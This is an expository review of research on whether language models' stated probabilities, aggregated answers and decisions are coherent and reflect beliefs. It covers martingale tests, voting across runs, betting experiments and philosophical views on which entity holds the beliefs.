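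Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a related requirement called the martingale property. A forecaster who learns from exchangeable data by Bayes' rule should not, on average, change a forecast by imagining more data. If *Z*₁ to *Zₙ* are the observed tosses, the forecast for the next toss must equal the forecast for any later toss:

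$$P(Z_{n+1} = z \mid Z_{1:n}) = P(Z_{n+k} = z \mid Z_{1:n}).$$

To estimate the right side, an examiner has the model generate the tosses in between, records its forecast for the later toss, and averages the forecasts over many such continuations.

For example, a Bayesian who starts by treating every bias of the coin as equally likely will put the probability of heads at (7 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 2/3. After imagining one more toss, the forecast becomes 9/13 if the imagined toss was heads and 8/13 if it was tails. The average is still

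$$\frac{2}{3} \times \frac{9}{13} + \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{8}{13} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

If a model moved to 0.75 after an imagined head and 0.62 after an imagined tail, its average forecast would rise to 0.71, making it more confident of heads without seeing another toss. Falck and colleagues call such a change an introspective hallucination. Their example is a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a model to fill in the rest. If the model violates the martingale property, the prediction for a patient can depend on the order in which the company fills in the others.

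They tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models on simulated coin tosses. When the models continued a sequence of 50 tosses for another 25, most passed, although GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more common when the models continued for 100 tosses. Some failures are to be expected over a long continuation, because a model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each toss will do so at least once in 63% of 100-toss continuations. But models also failed on short continuations. In a test with normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on descriptions of patients with a symptom and a disease.

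Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exact Bayesian learners but argue that their departures from Bayes' rule may cost little. They measure the cost by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, between the correct Bayesian forecast *b* and the model's forecast. Let *q*ᵍ be the model's forecast when it sees the evidence in order *g*, and *q̄* the average of its forecasts over all the orders. Then

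$$\text{average over } g \text{ of } \mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, q^g) = \mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, \bar{q}) + J.$$

The left side is the expected loss from using one order. The first term on the right is the loss that remains after averaging, and *J* is the loss that averaging removes. *J* is never negative, and it is zero if the order makes no difference.

Suppose the correct forecast is 0.7, and a model forecasts 0.8 with the evidence in one order and 0.6 with it in the other. Using one order adds 0.036 bits to the expected log loss, averaged over the two orders. Averaging the two forecasts gives 0.7, which removes all of this excess loss. If the model forecasts 0.8 and 0.9 instead, using one order adds 0.131 bits, and averaging only reduces this to 0.104 because it can't remove an error that both forecasts share, which here is being too high.

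This equation holds for any forecaster, including a very bad one, so it does not show that a language model's average forecast is Bayesian. Chlon and colleagues use measurements to support that claim. After 256 tosses in a single order, Qwen2.5-7B's forecasts were only 0.020 bits worse than the Bayesian forecast, and the 14B version's were 0.011 bits worse. After only a few tosses, the average forecasts were closer to the Bayesian answer than to the raw frequency of heads.

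Averaging made less difference on real questions. Chlon and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B eight worked examples before each of 1,200 exam questions and tried 16 orders of the examples. Averaging over the orders raised accuracy only from 69.9% to 70.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The averaged forecasts were wrong on 359 questions, and on 319 of those, the model was wrong in every order.

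The two studies also average over different things. A model whose forecasts depended only on the number of heads and tails, not their order, could still move to 0.75 or 0.62 after an imagined toss. Averaging over orders would change none of its forecasts, so it would still violate the martingale property. "Bayesian in expectation" can therefore fairly describe the accuracy of the average forecasts on simple tasks, but it does not resolve Falck and colleagues' objection that the models fail a requirement of Bayesian learning.

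Averaging over orders is justified only if the order carries no information. An examiner could shuffle three independent letters about the bridge, but not three drafts of its budget, because the last draft replaces the others. Chlon and colleagues also tested a task in which the position of the first example mattered. When they disrupted the model's information about which example came first, its average log loss (a penalty for giving the right answer a low probability) rose from 0.12 to 0.66.

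### Asking for several estimates in one answer

An examiner could save time by asking for several estimates in a single reply and averaging them. Psychologists have found that the average of two or more guesses from the same person can be more accurate than a single guess. Jhang tested a version of this on language models by asking for five probabilities, each with a weight, and calculating the weighted mean.

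One question described Tomasz, who keeps a notebook of every bird species he has seen, and asked how likely it was that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2% when asked directly. When asked for five estimates, it gave 0.5% (weight 0.15), 1% (0.30), 2% (0.30), 3% (0.15) and 5% (0.10). The weighted mean is 1.925%, almost the same as the direct answer.

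Before collecting the main data, Jhang specified 45 tests of whether the five-estimate format would change familiar biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number or neglecting base rates. Eleven showed a change in the predicted direction. Only one of those changes was larger than the minimum Jhang had set in advance as meaningful, and it was for the worse. In that test, the prompt told GPT-OSS-120B that an event had happened and then asked how likely the event was. The model's answers were further below 100% in the five-estimate format, possibly because varied estimates can't go above 100%.

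A later experiment measured the effect of asking for weights separately from the effect of using them. Asking a model for weights as well as estimates raised three measures of error by 2 to 4 percentage points. Using the weights a model had already written, instead of taking a plain average of the same estimates, changed those errors by less than 0.1 points. So the request for weights had changed the estimates themselves, and comparing only the two ways of averaging would have missed nearly all of the effect.

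When a model gives five estimates in one reply, they are not separate samples, because the model writes each one with the earlier ones in its context. If the first is far too high, the other four may vary around it. A narrow spread within one reply therefore does not show that separate runs would agree.

### Whether the verdict is about the model

Wang and colleagues describe voting as a kind of "self-ensemble", in which every answer comes from a single model. With enough runs, the vote on one question almost always gives the model's most probable answer, so it would be natural to treat the result as the model's own judgement, as one might treat an answer from greedy decoding.

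Judging a majority vote is harder to defend when several questions are linked. In the three bridge runs, the answer to the last question is "Yes" if software deduces it from the majority answers to the first two, and "No" if software counts the votes on the last question itself. The model's answers are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from whoever chose the rule. An examiner who calls the model incoherent because the majority answers were "Yes, Yes, No" is faulting it for a combination that it did not give in any run.

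The verdict depends partly on why someone combined the answers. If the aim was only to reduce noise, as when a scientist averages repeated measurements, an incoherent mean of stated probabilities is evidence against the model, because coherent runs could not have produced it. A contradictory vote or an incoherent set of medians is weaker evidence, because voting or taking medians could have caused the problem, so the examiner should check the separate runs before blaming the model. If the model answered each question in a separate call, no run contains a complete set of answers to check, but the examiner can still test whether some mixture of consistent sets would produce the observed proportions, as one would for 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3.

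A coherent aggregate does not show that the model is rational either. Majority answers can be consistent with each other even when many of the individual runs contradict themselves. Averages over different questions can also form a ranking that the model never gave, as happened with the pooled moral choices.

If voting is part of a product, the product should be judged separately from the model. Suppose the council's website runs the model 101 times on each question and shows residents only the winning answers. If those answers are that the council has the money, that it has permission and that it does not have both, the website's answers contradict each other. Changing the voting rule would fix this, but switching to another model that gives the same proportions would not. A product can also be coherent when its model's stated probabilities are not. If a model states probabilities of 50%,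 40% and 30% for approval, rejection and postponement, software can divide each by their total of 120% and show residents coherent forecasts. The website should get credit for that, but someone who used the same model without the software would still get the incoherent numbers.

A panel of judges can likewise contradict itself when none of its members does. The comparison is less helpful on accuracy. Judges have different training and experience and may notice different facts, so their mistakes may cancel out. The runs of one model all share the same weights, so if those weights favor a wrong answer, a vote over 101 runs will usually give that answer too.

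## Checking stated probabilities against decisions, and one run against another

A model may write that a patient has a 15% chance of kidney disease and then, when told to recommend a test if the chance is at least 10%, recommend no test. An examiner who treats the written number as the model's belief will call the decision irrational. One who treats token probabilities as the belief may disagree. A third could treat every answer and decision as imperfect evidence of one hidden degree of belief, and check whether a single value for that belief can predict them all.

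This approach draws on interpretationism, a view in the philosophy of mind. As Goldstein and Lederman put it, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational.

### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, a model read a patient's profile from an American health survey and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who the hidden werewolves are, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and predicted which of two conditions would have the higher average outcome.

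The models answered 16 questions about every case, at temperature 1 and with reasoning before each answer. Three questions were about how likely the event was, and the models answered one with a number, one with a phrase such as "Somewhat unlikely", and one by choosing among five ranges. The other 13 called for a decision. One was a direct question, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 presented four decision problems in three ways each.

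Take one of the patients, a 70-year-old man with no high blood pressure, diabetes or history of heart disease. Suppose a model's degree of belief that he has kidney disease is 15%. The threshold version tells the model to screen him if the probability is at least some figure, such as 20%. In the cost version, missing a case of the disease costs *r* times as much as screening a healthy person. The bet version asks whether to recommend a bet that gains *r* points if he has the disease and loses one point if he does not. If *p* is the probability of disease, the bet gains on average

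$$r\,p - (1 - p),$$

which is positive when *p* is greater than 1/(*r* + 1). The same condition decides whether screening has the lower expected cost. Each value of *r* therefore has a matching threshold:

| *r* | Matching threshold | Average gain from the bet | Expected cost of not screening | Expected cost of screening | Screen or bet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | −0.55 | 0.30 | 0.85 | No |
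| 4 | 20% | −0.25 | 0.60 | 0.85 | No |
| 9 | 10% | 0.50 | 1.35 | 0.85 | Yes |
| 19 | 5% | 2.00 | 2.85 | 0.85 | Yes |

A model that assigns a 15% probability and follows its instructions should give the same answer to all three versions in each row. Risk aversion could justify turning down a favorable bet, but not ignoring an explicit threshold.

Smolin and Wilder assign each case a hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. They assume that the probability the model writes varies randomly around *z*. For decision *j*, they assume that the chance of a "yes" rises with *z*:

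$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{yes}_j \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0.$$

The logit is the log-odds. The constants α and β describe how the model makes that decision, and Smolin and Wilder estimate them from its answers instead of assuming that it follows the prompt. They also assume that the 16 answers are independent once *z* is fixed, so *z* has to account for any dependence among them.

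For example, a model told to screen when its belief is above 20% might have an α of 1.7 and a β of 2. It then screens half the time when its belief is 30%, and only 38% of the time when its belief is 25%. The model is not following its instructions, but someone who knows its belief and the two constants can predict its decisions fairly well.

Smolin and Wilder estimated the constants on most of the cases and set a fifth aside for testing. For each test case, they inferred *z* from the answers to the three probability questions alone and predicted the 13 decisions. They then inferred *z* from the decisions and predicted the probability answers. For the most capable models, the predictions correctly ordered two cases with different answers 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving each case a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions.

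The best models were also predictable in unfamiliar situations. Smolin and Wilder estimated the constants from two of the three versions of the decision problems, or from two of the three domains, and used them to predict the third. The predictions stayed accurate for the strongest models but got much worse for weaker ones.

They then measured how much an observer could learn from the written probability alone. Suppose all the other answers together let an observer rank cases correctly 90% of the time, and the written probability alone allows 88%. Guessing achieves 50%, so the written probability provides 38 of the 40 points gained over guessing, or 95% of the predictive value. For the best models, the measured share was over 90%. The stated probability is therefore a good guide to what these models will do, which supports Wagner and Abend's preference for stated probabilities, although they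 did not give this reason.

It is a worse guide in weaker models, which often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to act on the equivalent threshold. Smolin and Wilder compared three models' fitted thresholds with the instructed ones. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three, followed its instructions most closely.

However, predictable decisions do not guarantee coherent probabilities. All 16 questions about a patient concern the same event, so a model that gave a 60% chance of disease and, if asked, a 60% chance of no disease could still do well. The patients also differ in age and health, which makes many pairs easy to rank. A simple risk calculator that computed one score per patient and compared it with the threshold would pass perfectly, though few people would say it has beliefs. Smolin and Wilder accept that a skeptic could agree with all their results and still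 deny that language models have beliefs.

### When models act against their stated probabilities

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025), Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues reached a much less favorable conclusion. They tested seven older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They measured each model's probability for an event, then showed it the market's probability, gave it an imaginary $100, and asked it to bet in line with its beliefs.

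Suppose a model gives the bridge a 30% chance of approval and the market gives it 10%. A ticket that pays a dollar if the council approves the bridge costs 10 cents and is worth 30 cents by the model's estimate. A ticket on the opposite outcome costs 90 cents and is worth only 70. The model should bet on approval even though it considers approval unlikely. At most 79% of any model's bets were on the side that was the better bet by its own probabilities, and several strong models, including the GPT models, bet the other way more often than not.

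A model might reasonably lower its 30% estimate after seeing the market's 10%, but that would not explain betting against approval, because any compromise between the two is still above 10% and makes approval the better bet. More likely, the model mistakenly bets on the outcome that seems more probable instead of the ticket that is underpriced. Pal and colleagues had checked that most of the models could bet sensibly on a fair coin, but that check could not reveal this mistake because neither side of a fair coin is more probable.

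The models did better in two other tests. In one, they could look up the answer to a trivia question if they were unsure. In the other, a user told them their answer was wrong. They generally searched or gave in to the user more often when their confidence was low, but the relationship was only moderate. Better calibrated models were hardly more consistent, with an average correlation between calibration and consistency of 0.17 across all the tests.

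Pal and colleagues found that stated confidence was less consistent with behavior on average (0.36) than token probability (0.47) or agreement among repeated answers (0.61). But the averages come from different tests. They used stated confidence in the betting and search tests, and agreement among answers only in the test with the user. The ranking, which seems to contradict Smolin and Wilder, may therefore reflect how hard each test was.

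If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% confident. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a similar failure, in which models kept answering even when the penalties were high, although a simple rule based on their stated confidence would have avoided large losses.

### Information that appears only in the decision

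Pal and colleagues had to assume what the models were trying to achieve. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, avoid this by testing two conditions that should hold whatever a model's goals are. First, as the model's stated probability of a disease rises, its decisions should shift toward those that make more sense if the patient is ill. Second, the decision should provide no information about whether the patient is ill beyond what the stated probability already provides.

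A model could fail the second condition even if it gave 100 patients the same 20% chance of heart disease. Suppose that, in separate conversations, it diagnoses 50 of them as ill, and 15 of those 50 have the disease, compared with 5 of the other 50. The diagnoses would then seem to reflect information about the patients that is missing from the stated probabilities.

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks. The second condition failed in all 16 combinations of model and task, though mostly by small amounts for the stronger models. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the disease by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek, and by 15% for Llama. Decisions shifted in the wrong direction in one of the 16 combinations.

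Random variation could cause the same failure without hidden knowledge. Suppose the model's real degree of belief was 30% for half of the 100 patients and 10% for the rest, but it wrote 20% for all of them. If its decisions followed its real beliefs, they would differ between the two groups. Smolin and Wilder's method allows for this by treating the written number as a noisy measurement. When they replaced that number with the hidden *z*, the decisions of capable models usually contained little additional information, under 5% by their measure. But they inferred *z* partly from the decisions they were testing, which makes the condition easier to satisfy.

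Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the stated probabilities obeyed a version of the law of total probability. Most models did worse than a simple statistical baseline, and the models whose decisions best matched their probabilities were not reliably the most coherent. An examiner therefore needs to test separately whether a model's forecasts are open to a Dutch book and whether its decisions match them.

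### Evidence that confidence affects decisions

A stated probability can predict a decision without influencing it, because both may depend on something else. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tests for influence by changing confidence inside a model. The researchers first measured several models' confidence on multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions with an added option to abstain. Confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second about ten times as strongly as other predictors, such as the question's topic.

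For the causal test, the researchers recorded the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B on 25 questions where it was confident and 25 where it was not. It had answered all 50 correctly, so the two groups differed in confidence but not in accuracy. The researchers then calculated the difference between the two groups' average activity. Adding this difference to the model's activity on new questions made Gemma abstain less often, and subtracting it made Gemma abstain more often.

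Both token probability and stated confidence helped predict abstention, even though stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The researchers also decoded the model's activity just before it answered, and concluded that each measure captures only part of a richer internal state. This is compatible with Smolin and Wilder's single hidden number, which only has to predict 16 answers about one event, not describe everything inside the model.

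The experiment shows that confidence can affect a model's decision, but not that the decision is right. A model could abstain more often as its confidence falls and still answer far too many questions. The researchers left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of questions, so their results cover only models that abstained more often.

### Predictable decisions and correct decisions

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from what they count as success. A model might accept a bet only when its degree of belief is above 40%, whatever the odds. Offered a gain of four points against a loss of one, it should accept at any probability above 20%. If it states 30% and declines, Pal and colleagues would count a contradiction between belief and action. Smolin and Wilder would estimate a threshold of 40% for that question and correctly predict the refusal, so the model's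 belief would explain its behavior even though declining at 30% is a poor decision.

The models and tasks also matter. Smolin and Wilder found that coherence rose with capability, and their best results come from newer, more capable models. Their bets stated the gain and loss directly, while a model betting on Metaculus had to compare its own probability with someone else's. Pal and colleagues suggest two further explanations, which could both be true: the usual ways of measuring confidence may miss the belief a model acts on, or a model may have no fixed confidence that it uses in every setting.

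Even when a simple rule predicts a model's decisions, the model may not describe the rule correctly. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked models to choose between options, such as two drugs each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and to name the attribute that mattered most. A formula fitted to earlier choices predicted new ones 80% of the time, but the models named the attribute with the most weight in the formula only 61% of the time. A model's stated probability may therefore predict its decisions well even when its stated reasons do not.

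### How much a belief depends on the reasoning in one run

Smolin and Wilder's main test combines answers from different runs, each with its own reasoning. The hidden number describes what those runs have in common, and the model may not have had exactly that degree of belief in any single run.

To see how much the runs differ, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about 30 cases per domain, five times per case, without asking them for a probability. They then restarted the model five times from each piece of reasoning and asked for a probability. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities for the same case.

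If a model's answers about one patient vary both between pieces of reasoning and after the same reasoning, asking repeatedly after one piece of reasoning can make the estimate look more precise than it is. Suppose the average answer varies between pieces of reasoning with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and individual answers vary around each average with a standard deviation of another 10 points. The mean of five answers that follow the same reasoning then has a standard error of about 11 points, compared with 6.3 points for the mean of five complete runs, each with new reasoning.

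Half of the variation comes from the reasoning, but this proportion does not show how large the variation is. A model whose answers all fell between 14% and 16% could show the same proportion. So Smolin and Wilder also used answers from one run to predict answers from another. Predictions were usually better, sometimes much better, when both sets of answers followed the same reasoning. But answers that followed different reasoning still had considerable predictive value, presumably because the model's training gives all its runs much of the same knowledge. Some of what an examiner might call belief is therefore shared across the model's runs, and some arises during a run.

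### The model, the conversation or the persona

Philosophers disagree about which of these has the beliefs. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the term "quasi-beliefs" to leave open whether they are real beliefs, and attributes them to a virtual entity tied to a conversation. According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), Chalmers rejects the model itself as the believer because it is an abstract function that does not change during a conversation and behaves very differently in different ones. The hardware is no better a candidate, since a conversation may run on several servers, each of which may handle many other conversations.

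That leaves the virtual instance, the model as it runs in one conversation, wherever the computing takes place. Goldstein and Lederman also attribute beliefs to instances, because they think no single set of beliefs and desires predicts everything a model does. But some products switch between models partway through a conversation, so Chalmers prefers a "thread", a series of instances that each take over the conversation from the one before.

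Beckmann and Butlin argue that such a switch replaces one mind with another. As a model reads and writes, it stores internal results for each token, which can include plans, and uses them later. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it represented "rabbit" internally before it began the line, which ended with that word. A different model that took over after "His hunger" would have the words but not the plan, and might end the line with "habit". If the same model continues on another server, it can rebuild nearly the same internal state from the text.

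Beckmann and Butlin add two views based on personas, which are stable characters with recognizable values and traits, such as the helpful assistant that developers train a model to be. A long conversation can push a model into a different persona that claims to be conscious. In a small experiment with Qwen 3 32B, they edited the stored results of such a conversation to move the persona back toward the assistant, without changing the text. When asked ten times who it was, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the edited model always called itself a "language model".

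On the instance-persona view, such a change of persona within a conversation creates a new mind. On the model-persona view, the same mind is present whenever a given model adopts a given persona, even in unrelated conversations. These views matter for belief because some research suggests that which claims a model internally represents as true or false changes with its persona. Playing a role usually changes a model less deeply. A model told to play Charles Darwin can imitate him convincingly while its representation of what is true stays largely the same.

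A defender of the virtual instance can reply that people survive drastic changes of personality. A new persona also has access to everything the old one stored, much as an injured person may keep their memories. Beckmann and Butlin consider this a real drawback of the instance-persona view, but think none of the three views is easy to dismiss.

The choice determines whether two conflicting answers count against a single believer:

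| Conflicting answers | Model | Virtual instance | Thread | Instance-persona | Model-persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation, same model and persona | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One conversation, after a change of persona | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| One conversation, after a change of model | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Two conversations, same model and persona | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

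Other philosophers doubt that any of these entities has a mind. Beckmann and Butlin discuss the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who holds that too little connects one step of a conversation to the next for a lasting mind to exist. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) argue, against Birch, that characters with minds are possible. *Fictionalism about Personas* treats personas as fictional characters that the model generates, which would make a contradiction between two answers more like an inconsistency in a novel. An examiner can still use Smolin and Wilder's comparison of runs to find out which grouping of answers makes a model's behavior easiest to predict.

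### What coherence demands within a run and across runs

Within a run, the probabilities and decisions that follow from the same reasoning should be consistent. This is hard to test by asking several questions in a row, because the model can work out later answers from earlier ones. Using Smolin and Wilder's restarts, an examiner could instead save the model's reasoning about the bridge, restart the model many times from that point, and ask some copies for the probability of approval and others for the probability of failure. The copies would share the same reasoning without seeing each other's answers. If the average answers did not sum to 100%, different reasoning could not explain the gap.

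The same method would help test preferences. If the saved reasoning had already weighed the three bridge designs, an examiner could have separate copies compare each pair. This would come closer to Birnbaum's blocks of choices, in which several answers come from one state of mind. But a model that reasons again after each restart may change its preferences, so the method works best when the examiner can turn further reasoning off.

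A model's probabilities can be coherent within every run but incoherent across runs. Suppose half of a model's runs produce optimistic reasoning and give the bridge an 80% chance of approval, while the other half produce pessimistic reasoning and give it 40%, with the remaining probability in each run going to failure. If the examiner asks about approval in some runs and about failure in others, the averages should be 60% and 40%. But asking about failure may itself make pessimistic reasoning more likely. If three quarters of the runs with that question are pessimistic, the average probability of failure will be 50%, and the two averages will sum to 110%. Averaging more runs will not remove the extra 10 points, even though the beliefs within each run are coherent.

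This is incoherent if we attribute beliefs to the model, because the wording of the question changed its opinion about the same event. But if we attribute beliefs to each instance, the runs are like a group of people who disagree, none of whom is irrational. To distinguish this kind of incoherence from incoherence within a run, the examiner could have every run reason about the bridge before telling it which question to answer.

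Differences between runs can also change decisions. If one run gives the 70-year-old patient a 15% chance of kidney disease and another gives him 8%, a rule to screen at 10% will lead to opposite recommendations. Each recommendation is consistent with the probability from its own run, but whether the patient is screened depends on which reasoning the software happened to sample. A hospital has good reason to object to that, whether or not either run is irrational. It could average the probabilities from several runs and apply the threshold once. With these two runs the average is 11.5%, so the patient would be screened.
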